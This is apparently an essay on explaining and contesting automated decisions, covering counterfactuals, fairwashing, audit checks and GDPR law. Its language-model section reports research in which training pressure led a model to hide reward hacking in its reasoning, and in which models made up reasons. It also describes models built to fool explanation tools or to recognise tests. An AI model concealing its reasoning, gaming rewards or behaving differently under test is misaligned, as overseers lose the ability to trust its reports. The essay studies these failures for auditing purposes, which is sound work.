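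Shapley values show why an auditor has to test faithfulness and informativeness separately. Sovrano and colleagues gave exact Shapley values the top score for faithfulness, but if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, Ana can't use hers to infer anything about how it treats any other applicant. The same is true of models that add up a separate curve for each input, if the curves can change arbitrarily from one value to the next. Ana's Shapley value for income then reflects the height of the income curve at 34,000 euros but not at 36,000. The owner of such a model can solve this by publishing the curves.

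A guarantee about how sharply the score can change also makes counterfactuals more useful. Suppose the lender tells Ana that with an income of 37,000 euros she would have scored 41 and got the loan. This describes only one hypothetical applicant, and an erratic enough model could still refuse her at 37,100. If the lender also guaranteed that, above 35,000 euros, a change of 1,000 euros never moves the score by more than one point, Ana would know that any income from 36,000 to 38,000 would have been enough, with her other details unchanged.

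Ana learns something further if the lender guarantees that no nearer counterfactual exists. On the distance measure in the earlier example, an extra 2,000 euros of income is as big a change as 500 euros less debt. If the extra income is guaranteed to be the nearest change that would have succeeded, she knows that paying off 400 euros of debt would not have been enough. In practice, search software doesn't guarantee this, because it stops at a nearby solution without proving that it is the nearest.

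Publishing more explanations doesn't help. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, apart from a technical condition on overlapping if-then rules.

These results concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Training rarely produces the most erratic model that the data allow, so an explanation may still be good evidence when it isn't proof. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probability to future work, and they don't object to using such explanations to debug a model. A stated limit on a model's complexity is reassuring only if the limit is low. A boosted model that adds up 500 trees of depth six can behave like a single tree of depth 3,000. The proof for limited depth requires a sample larger than 2 to the power of the depth, which is 8 for a tree of depth three but far larger than any real dataset for one of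 depth 3,000.

### Explainers with something to lose

The negative results hold even when the owner wants to be helpful, and many owners have reasons not to be. If Ana learns about the four-point deduction, she might complain about it, a competitor might copy it, and other applicants might find ways around it. Her only explanation also comes from the company whose decision she may want to challenge.

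Sebastian Bordt and colleagues examined this conflict in a 2022 paper, *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A developer looking for faults in her own model benefits from an accurate explanation, but a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues found that after-the-fact methods often give conflicting explanations and are sensitive to their settings. The conflict between methods, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called the "disagreement problem", let Ana's lender choose which reasons to stress.

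*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines how someone could cherry-pick explanations and whether anyone would notice. In its example, a lender, Bob, tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. This is true, and two years later she gets the loan. But she would also have got it the first time if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, but he broke this rule, giving two changes rather than one, to hide the role of gender.

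Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the explainer's own criterion. An explainer can evade this definition by choosing the criterion after seeing the counterfactuals. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman in a temporary job earns 25,000 euros, and the lender finds five counterfactuals that would reverse its refusal. The one that changes the fewest inputs has her earning 28,000 euros and being a man. If the lender instead measures overall distance on rescaled inputs, the best one has her earning 26,000 euros, in a permanent job and a year older, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor who is told only which criterion the lender used will see nothing wrong.

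Hinns and colleagues conclude that detecting cherry-picked counterfactuals is "extremely limited in practice", even for an auditor with full access to the procedure, because the measured quality of valid counterfactuals often varies more than cherry-picking changes it. They recommend standardised and reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cheating later. For example, a lender could deposit its method, distance measure and random seed with an auditor before making any decisions. The lender could still choose a criterion in advance that tends to hide the role of gender, so the auditor should also change the applicant's gender and see whether the decision changes.

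A developer can also build a model that misleads the explanation method. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial variants of a case, many of which look unlike any real person. Hinns and colleagues describe earlier work by Dylan Slack and others on models that were biased on real data but whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked unbiased. A scoring company could use the same technique to penalise real applicants for their surnames while applying a harmless formula to any input that looks like a test.

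An owner can also train a second model that closely imitates an unfair one but has more acceptable explanations, a practice researchers have called "fairwashing" since 2019. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. The survey treats such results as a limit on what explanations can guarantee, which still leaves room for useful audits.

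### When a language model writes its own reasons

Language models can give reasons for their decisions in words, and many write a chain of thought, a text that works towards the answer step by step. An employer that screens applicants with such a model can get a paragraph of reasons for each rejection at almost no extra cost. But the model generates this paragraph in much the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the decision, so the employer may still need a separate explanation method.

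Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a high mark without doing the task properly, accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms referring to it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

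In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and no production model came from it, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models under too much of this pressure also learned to hide their intentions. An auditor who counted admissions in Google's run would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

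Other studies test whether the reasons match the decision. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) took cases where a model gave a missing fact as its reason for rejecting a candidate, supplied the fact, and asked again. The candidates were mostly films and people in a quiz dataset. In one case, a model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. The model chose that film when Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, but kept its original choice when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

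The results were mixed. In one test of three small models on 387 questions, when only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one, with an uncertainty range from 1.5 to 8.3. The same test on three other models found no reliable effect. In a version with more candidates, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile of the rejected candidate the model had named than to the profile of one it hadn't mentioned. A stated reason may therefore correctly indicate whose profile matters but not which fact does.

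Rastogi also found that in about 32% of rejections that named a specific gap, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A job applicant rejected for lacking a qualification that was in her CV could spot the mistake without access to the model. All the models in this study were small, and larger ones may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which changes to a text would reverse their decisions, and the larger models gave more faithful answers. One style of prompt made the answers look more like human reasoning and made them less faithful.

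### Whether stated reasons help people predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested something close to informativeness in practice. They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, along with some moral dilemmas. Other models then predicted how each model would answer a similar question, first with only its original answer and then with its explanation as well. The measure is

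gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% has a gain of 10/30, or 33% of the possible improvement.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gains were slightly but consistently smaller, at 28% to 33% compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Much of the useful information therefore didn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself, and an outsider could have supplied it by making a sensible guess.

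Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve. The stated principle would reassure most readers, but the second choice contradicts it.

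The average gain does not help someone who receives one of the misleading explanations, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so the exact rates may have changed.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

A prediction test can miss a small influence that affects many people. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven language models. Their method works as follows:

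1. A language model reads some of the applications and suggests factors that might influence decisions.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises a factor and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. A statistical test checks whether the factor shifts the decisions in one direction more than chance would.
5. Another language model checks how often the reasons cite the factor when the decision changes. If they do so in at most 30% of these cases, the factor counts as undisclosed.

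On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed between versions of an application, the model's explanations mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other, and either explanation would have seemed plausible on its own.

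In the hiring test, several models favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and several favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black by a similar amount. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any consistent influence, whether or not it is unfair. About a third of the biases they report have uncertainty ranges that include zero, so an auditor should confirm a finding on new applications before accusing anyone.

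These results are consistent with those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that misleading explanations usually had more to do with factors such as education than with race or sex. An explanation can be useful and still omit an influence that changes one decision in 30. An applicant cannot discover such an influence because she sees only one version of her application.

In an older kind of test, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the model mentions using it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that models trained to reason mentioned relying on hints less than 20% of the time, though such models are generally more faithful than others. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models follow these hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to measure. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that the hints no longer influence the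 model.

### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have found similar gaps in people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. This closely resembles the tests in which language models don't mention a hint.

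People also give reasons for choices they never made. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then secretly handed participants the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

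Ana couldn't just trust a loan officer's account either. But the tasks in the two experiments are too different to show that people and models misreport at the same rate. Models are also easier to test, because an auditor can give a model the same application thousands of times with one detail changed, while a loan officer would soon notice. Human fallibility is therefore a poor reason to excuse a lender from testing its model.

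### Checks an auditor can run

A counterfactual is the easiest explanation to check. If the lender tells Ana that 2,000 euros more income would have been enough, an auditor can enter 36,000 euros and see whether the score reaches 40. Other checks need more cases or deeper access.

| Check | What it detects | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the changed details from a counterfactual | A false counterfactual | Ability to run the model |
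| Repeat the explanation with a new random seed, and for nearly identical people | Unstable explanations | The model and the explanation method |
| Change only a factor that the explanation names | Stated reasons that had no influence | Ability to run the model |
| Change only a factor that it leaves out, in many cases | Undisclosed influences | Ability to run the model thousands of times |
| Predict decisions in similar cases, with and without the explanation | Explanations that add nothing or mislead | Explanations and decisions for similar cases |
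| Rerun real past cases and compare the results with the records | A model that differs from the one in use, or behaves differently under test | Decision records and the model |
| Compare explanations with a procedure fixed in advance | Some cherry-picking | A dated copy of the procedure and the model |
| Verify a limit on the model's depth or steepness | Explanations that support no conclusion about other cases | The model's structure |
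| Insert an error into a language model's reasoning and let it continue | Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on | Ability to edit the reasoning |
| Trace the computation behind the answer | Reasoning that the model invented to fit the answer | The model's internal values |
| Find out whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning | Pressure to write acceptable reasons | The builder's training records |

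Generating the explanation again takes little effort and is often worthwhile, because Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME, Anchors and DiCE the same lowest mark for stability. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a method can repeat the same error.

Checks for undisclosed influences need a large sample. With 100 pairs of applications, an effect of 3.7 percentage points would be a difference of about four decisions, which chance could easily produce. The auditor should also use realistic applications, because a model designed to recognise tests will do so more easily if the applications look strange.

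If an auditor inserts an error into a language model's written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have corrected the error. The unchanged answer alone doesn't show which happened. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that models often continue writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. It also reports that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. A simple yes-or-no decision on a loan may not require written reasoning, so results from difficult mathematics problems may not apply to it.

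Some faults in an explanation can be found only by examining the model's internals. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* cites a study in which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that the model sometimes made up a chain of reasoning to support a given answer, and the text alone didn't reveal this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another method, which removes the knowledge behind one reasoning step from the model and checks whether the answer changes. Both methods need access that an owner who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

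A lender that buys Ana's score from another company may not even be able to run the model on altered applications. It should negotiate that access, and the right to see the explanation procedure and relevant training records, before it signs the contract, because it will have less bargaining power once it depends on the score.

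## Giving the person grounds to challenge the decision

An explanation can pass all of these checks even when the decision is wrong. Suppose Ana owes 3,000 euros, but the scoring company counted her loan twice and recorded 6,000. With the correct figure, her score is 34 + 10 − 3 = 41. The four-point deduction doesn't apply to debts this small, so the lender should approve her. Instead, it refuses her and explains that she needed 2,000 euros more income. An auditor would confirm that this explanation accurately describes the model.

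### Advice for next time, or a case against the refusal

The lender's explanation gives Ana recourse by telling her how to get a better decision next time, but to contest the refusal, she needs evidence that it was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the two by what the person believes. Someone who wants recourse accepts the decision and asks how to change her circumstances, while someone who contests it thinks the decision-maker was wrong about her and wants a decision that fits the facts.

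If the decision was correct, recourse helps people plan. Huang and Grote also report Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's argument that good advice gives people real options, so it must suggest things they can do and suit people with different amounts of time and money.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't always meet that standard, because it identifies what would have to be different but not how to bring it about. If Ana changes jobs to earn 2,000 euros more, her years in her current job drop to zero. On the lender's figures, her score becomes 36 + 0 − 6 = 30, which is lower than before. Karimi and colleagues therefore recommend using a model of cause and effect to look for the easiest action that would succeed once its side effects are counted. Freiesleben and colleagues add that recourse should make applicants more likely to repay the loan as well as to get it. Moving a debt into her partner's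 name might raise Ana's score without making her any more likely to repay.

The two purposes also need different information. For recourse, Ana needs to know about things she can change, such as her debt, while showing discrimination usually requires information about things a person can't easily change, such as race, gender or age. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes, as Huang and Grote point out.

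### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aim, whether or not that aim is morally good. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. This gives three decisions to compare:

- The normatively correct decision follows the fact that the decision-maker cares about. If Ana would repay the loan, the lender should approve her.
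- The epistemically correct decision follows the true odds for people with the same details. If the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, it should approve Ana if more than 90% of people with her income, debt and years in the job repay.
- The actual decision follows the model's estimate of those odds, based on whatever details the lender has on record.

In symbols, the three decisions are

d* = y

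d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

where 1 means approval, y is 1 if the person would repay, x is her true details and x̃ is her recorded details. The true probability of repayment is p, the model's estimate of it is p̂, and τ is the threshold the lender has chosen.

Suppose 94% of people with Ana's true details repay. Approving her would be epistemically correct, even if she turned out to be one of the 6% who don't. The lender accepted that risk when it set its threshold, and nobody can observe y before making the loan. A decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because p̂ differs from p, because x̃ differs from x, or both. In Ana's case, the error is in x̃.

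Most such disputes never reach court, so it helps that Ana can hold the lender to a standard it already accepts. But she can't use this approach to challenge the standard itself. Someone who objects to a 90% threshold, or to any use of surnames, needs a moral or legal argument, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave those to the literature on fairness.

### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

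Many writers hope that people will find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a standard dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. They trained a decision tree that refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant if the request had been for 1,382. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight, so asking for more money made approval more likely.

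This tree is obviously flawed, but that doesn't mean the refusal was wrong. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision, the tree made a mistake about one of them, and it might be the one approved at 1,382.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for three common methods, even when the common-sense rule is correct.

| Method | Rule that the explanation may conflict with | What the conflict establishes | An exception to the rule |
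|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | A wrong decision somewhere nearby | One applicant is 17 and the other is 18 |
| LIME | More of a good thing should never hurt | A wrong probability somewhere nearby, if LIME's formula fits well enough | Very high but irregular income from self-employment |
| Anchors | Certain facts are enough for approval | A wrong decision somewhere nearby, if the two rules overlap enough | A high salary combined with heavy debt |

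One of their counterexamples has a single input, x, between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals x. The lender wants to approve people whose chance is at least 0.5, but its model approves those between about 0.25 and 0.75. The model correctly refuses an applicant at 0.2 but wrongly approves the nearby counterfactual at 0.26, so the applicant has found a real error in how the model treats other people, not in their own refusal.

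LIME establishes even less. At x = 0.6, the same model estimates the chance of repayment at 0.8. Its estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance rises. LIME accurately shows this downward slope, but the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of x = 0.6, so the faulty estimates cause no wrong decisions there.

The German example shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in practice. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let the tree grow too complex, and it was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. They also chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. A lender whose model gave such strange results for cases similar to Ana's should still review her case, since errors in similar cases make an error in hers more likely.

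These comparisons can miss an error like Ana's. Even if the scoring formula correctly scores everyone whose details resemble those in her record, the decision to refuse her would still be wrong because those details aren't hers.

### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models disagree about a person. Some choices in training a model are arbitrary, such as the seed for the random numbers. Repeating the training with another seed can produce a model that is about as accurate overall but treats some individuals differently.

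Suppose the scoring company trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse Ana while 30 approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about her, so a model chosen at random had at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, assuming her recorded details are correct.

This is a strong reason to review the decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it. The 30% is the share of models produced by the same procedure that approved Ana, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. The majority that refused her may have been right. An even split would undermine the refusal more, because the lender would have little basis for preferring refusal to approval. Agreement among the models wouldn't prove a decision right, since all 100 learned from the same data and could share a mistake.

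Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to report this disagreement to the people affected. They would have the models drawn at random, without regard to the person's details, so that a lender can't choose models that happen to agree with its own. The sample also needs to be large enough, because a small one tends to understate the disagreement. The lender could answer the challenge by giving a good reason to think its own model is better than the alternatives.

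### A wrong entry in the record

Ana's argument is much simpler. If she proves that she owes 3,000 euros, the lender can put that figure into its own formula and get 41. To defend the refusal, the lender would have to question the formula it relies on for everyone else. A wrong entry is therefore probably the best of the three kinds of evidence in practice, provided the person can find it. The credit file might list a loan twice, show an old job or include a court judgment against someone with the same name, but applicants rarely see these entries.

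What Ana can discover depends on what the lender tells her. Everything in the left-hand column is true of the model or the record.

| What the lender tells Ana | What she could notice |
|---|---|
| She needed 2,000 euros more income | Nothing |
| She needed three more years in her job | Nothing |
| She needed 2,000 euros less debt | Nothing, and she may try to get her debt down to 1,000 euros |
| It would have approved her with a debt of 4,000 euros | She already owes less than that |
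| Her debt cost her four points compared with the average applicant, who owes 4,000 euros | She owes less than the average applicant, so her debt should have helped her |
| Its record shows a debt of 6,000 euros | The error itself |

The third and fourth rows describe the same counterfactual. A lender that states the required value, rather than the required change, gives the applicant a chance to spot a mistake. But the distance measure used earlier would make the software choose the first row, because the extra income was the smallest change, so an applicant given an explanation by a method designed for good advice would not see this error.

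If Ana follows the advice, she may spend a year getting a raise she didn't need. She would then get the loan, but the false debt would remain on her record and could count against her with every other lender that buys the score.

Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but she might be given a different one. They recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm the details. This is cheap and doesn't require anyone to explain the model. A lender could do it before deciding, so that a customer like Ana wouldn't be wrongly refused.

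### Facts the model never considered

The third kind of evidence concerns facts that the model doesn't use. Suppose Ana's debt really is 6,000 euros, but she also has 20,000 euros in savings. The refusal is correct according to the formula, which ignores savings, but may be wrong once someone takes them into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts of her essay.

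They support this by proving that using more facts can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker always estimates the odds perfectly. The result agrees with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on everything they know.

In practice, the lender can't know exactly how much 20,000 euros in savings improves Ana's chance of repaying, so she has to argue for a figure and an employee has to judge her argument. Applicants will also send only the facts that help them, so the employee may make some decisions worse. These problems are reasons to examine the evidence carefully, but they don't justify refusing to look at it. Freiesleben and colleagues think accepting such evidence matters most when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about the person.

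Even with an explanation, a person can't prove some mistakes, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Suppose every available fact suggests that a loan applicant won't repay, but she will be able to because she will win the lottery next year. She can't prove that today.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote view counterfactuals more favourably, partly because they set a lower standard for contestability. They distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and contestability requires only the first. A strange counterfactual might meet that standard even if it couldn't overturn the decision. A good complaints procedure would use both standards, because people often need a review to obtain the evidence that justifies a reversal.

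Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the employer would have interviewed him if he had been white, he has good grounds to demand a review. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on this even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

It is hard to choose the right counterfactual. A model might favour white men but treat everyone else alike. A Black woman would then see no difference if she changed only her race or only her gender on the form. She would have to change both to see one. With ten characteristics that the employer shouldn't use, and only one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

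Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him that the prediction depends on his diet, but he can use this to challenge the prediction only if he knows about iron, fatigue and his own disorder.

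Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose the changes themselves and query the model several times, ideally with a caseworker's help. A caseworker who had seen earlier complaints could ask questions that help an applicant decide what to test, just as a doctor's questions often help a patient work out which change in her life explains her headaches.

The best first query is probably the person's own true details. If Ana enters an income of 34,000 euros, five years in her job and a debt of 3,000 euros, she gets 41 instead of the 34 in her letter. She then knows that either her record was wrong or the lender used a different model. She can tell this without seeing the recorded values or understanding how the score works. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have this kind of access, for a limited set of inputs they choose.

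The number of queries has to be limited, because the answers can let someone reconstruct the model or learn about other people. A limit does little to protect a very simple model. Four well-chosen queries would be enough to work out Ana's formula outside the range where the four-point deduction applies. If the lender returned only "approve" or "refuse", each answer would reveal less of the formula, but Ana would also learn less from it. Huang and Grote suggest setting the limit according to what the person stands to lose, which would give someone facing prison far more queries than someone who wants a phone contract.

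### What European law lets the person demand

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract that cost 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment, but the agency cited trade secrecy. All it had told CK about its method was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

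In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to do so, although the agency had disclosed nothing more. CK went to court again. The Vienna court found signs that the agency's information was false, because it showed that CK had very good credit, while the operator had refused her based on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

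In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a case referred by a Vienna court, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR covers "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The right's main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision, so she must first be able to understand the reasons for it.

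The judgment gives fairly practical guidance on what to disclose:

- The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used, and the company can't avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complex.
- Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and easy to understand.
- It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court left it to the Vienna court to decide this for CK.

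An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the data about her, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt these disclosures as a minimum. But its objection to complex formulas doesn't prevent a company from disclosing a simple one. Ana's formula, with her figures and a sentence about the deduction, would probably meet the Court's standard.

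The third point creates a risk for people like Ana. A statement that she needed 2,000 euros more income could count as an adequate explanation, even though it hides the error. The Court of Justice of the European Union deals with errors in the data separately, under the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to the data itself. Ana should therefore ask for both the explanation and every recorded value that went into her score. If she asks only for the explanation, the lender could comply with the ruling without her learning of the error.

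This also helps settle a disagreement about counterfactuals. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, suggests that counterfactuals might be useful along the lines of the Court's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. Both can be right, because a counterfactual may satisfy the duty to explain the logic but can't replace access to the data or a real opportunity to contest the result.

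Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably covers all the evidence they recommend, but the support is clearer for some of it than for the rest. Ana's right to her recorded data is well established. Her right to express her view supports sending the lender evidence about her savings, though the GDPR doesn't specify how much weight the lender must give it. Queries and reports about disagreeing models depend on a broad reading of "meaningful information". The Court helps that reading by saying the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure, but it also requires a concise explanation and doesn't mention disagreeing models. Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on a recital about minimising errors, but a recital guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't create a duty by itself.

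### Trade secrets

The scoring company may reply that its formula is a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The formula might qualify, but that doesn't let the company decide what Ana may know.

If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret. A country can't fix the outcome in advance, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case, and the person must not be refused all information.

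This procedure allows someone independent to check a secret formula, so a company can't protect a false explanation just by calling the formula confidential. The affected person still learns less than she would from full disclosure, since the authority may understand the formula while she sees only a summary. In many cases, however, the company doesn't need to disclose the formula to anyone. It can show Ana the debt it recorded, correct the figure and run the score again.

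The larger problem may be time. CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 victory when the Court ruled more than five years later, and the case then went back to Vienna. Few people would litigate that long over 10 euros a month. Someone who needs a loan or a benefit has more at stake but can't wait years. A lender that includes an applicant's recorded values in the refusal letter therefore helps her more than a right she has to enforce in court.

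### What explanations do to the people who receive them

Technical explanations often don't suit even trained readers. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) studied how legal experts responded to explanations of machine learning models and concluded that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) cites research in which lawyers received passages with the most influential fragments highlighted. Lawyers are used to working with facts, arguments and evidence, and highlighting doesn't provide an argument. The paper concludes that consumers should get a rationale for a decision, but that technical explanations are the wrong way to provide one.

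People can also respond to an explanation without learning much from it. In a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results on seven-point scales.

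| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations made people feel that the process was fairer, and respect was the most important part of this. It accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. The effect doesn't seem to be limited to AI. In an earlier experiment, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. But they found no reliable effect among people who strongly attributed their case outcomes to external causes.

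Marius Claudy, one of the Dublin researchers, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. The press release presents the results as a way to strengthen trust in courts that use AI. Whether it is good that fewer people want to appeal depends on whether the rulings are correct. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and half of each group appeals without explanations. If explanations reduce this to 40% in both groups, the courts avoid 90 appeals against correct rulings, but ten more wrong rulings go unchallenged, which in criminal cases could leave ten people wrongly in prison.

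The results give some reason to worry about this. A general account of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal almost as much (0.80 points) as an account of how it reached its recommendation (0.93 points). Yet the losing party can learn very little from a general account about whether the court made a mistake in her case. If people trust a ruling mainly because an explanation makes them feel respected, a polite but inaccurate explanation could have a similar effect. Courts and companies therefore have a motive to explain decisions in a way that discourages complaints.

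Feeling respected has some value in itself. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a court's use of AI: it helps correct errors, and it respects their dignity. Someone who understands a correct ruling and decides not to appeal gains something, and also saves time and money. But it is hard to see how a court respects a person's dignity by giving her an explanation that makes her less likely to discover that the court has wronged her.

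The Dublin participants imagined their cases, and people with a real sentence or debt may react differently. Even with an explanation, the participants' average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. A more informative experiment would plant a mistake in some of the rulings, such as another person's conviction in the file, and compare how often people appeal the correct and incorrect ones. If the explanations gave people grounds for a challenge, they would make those with a wrong ruling more likely to appeal.

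## Identifying who must answer for the decision

Ana can prove that she owes 3,000 euros and not 6,000, but she still needs to know whom to send the proof to. The lender may say that it bought the score, and the scoring company may say that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. Both statements are true, so she can't tell who must answer for the decision until she has a clearer idea of what that involves.

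### What accountability consists of

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever calls the actor to account, such as a court, a regulator or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

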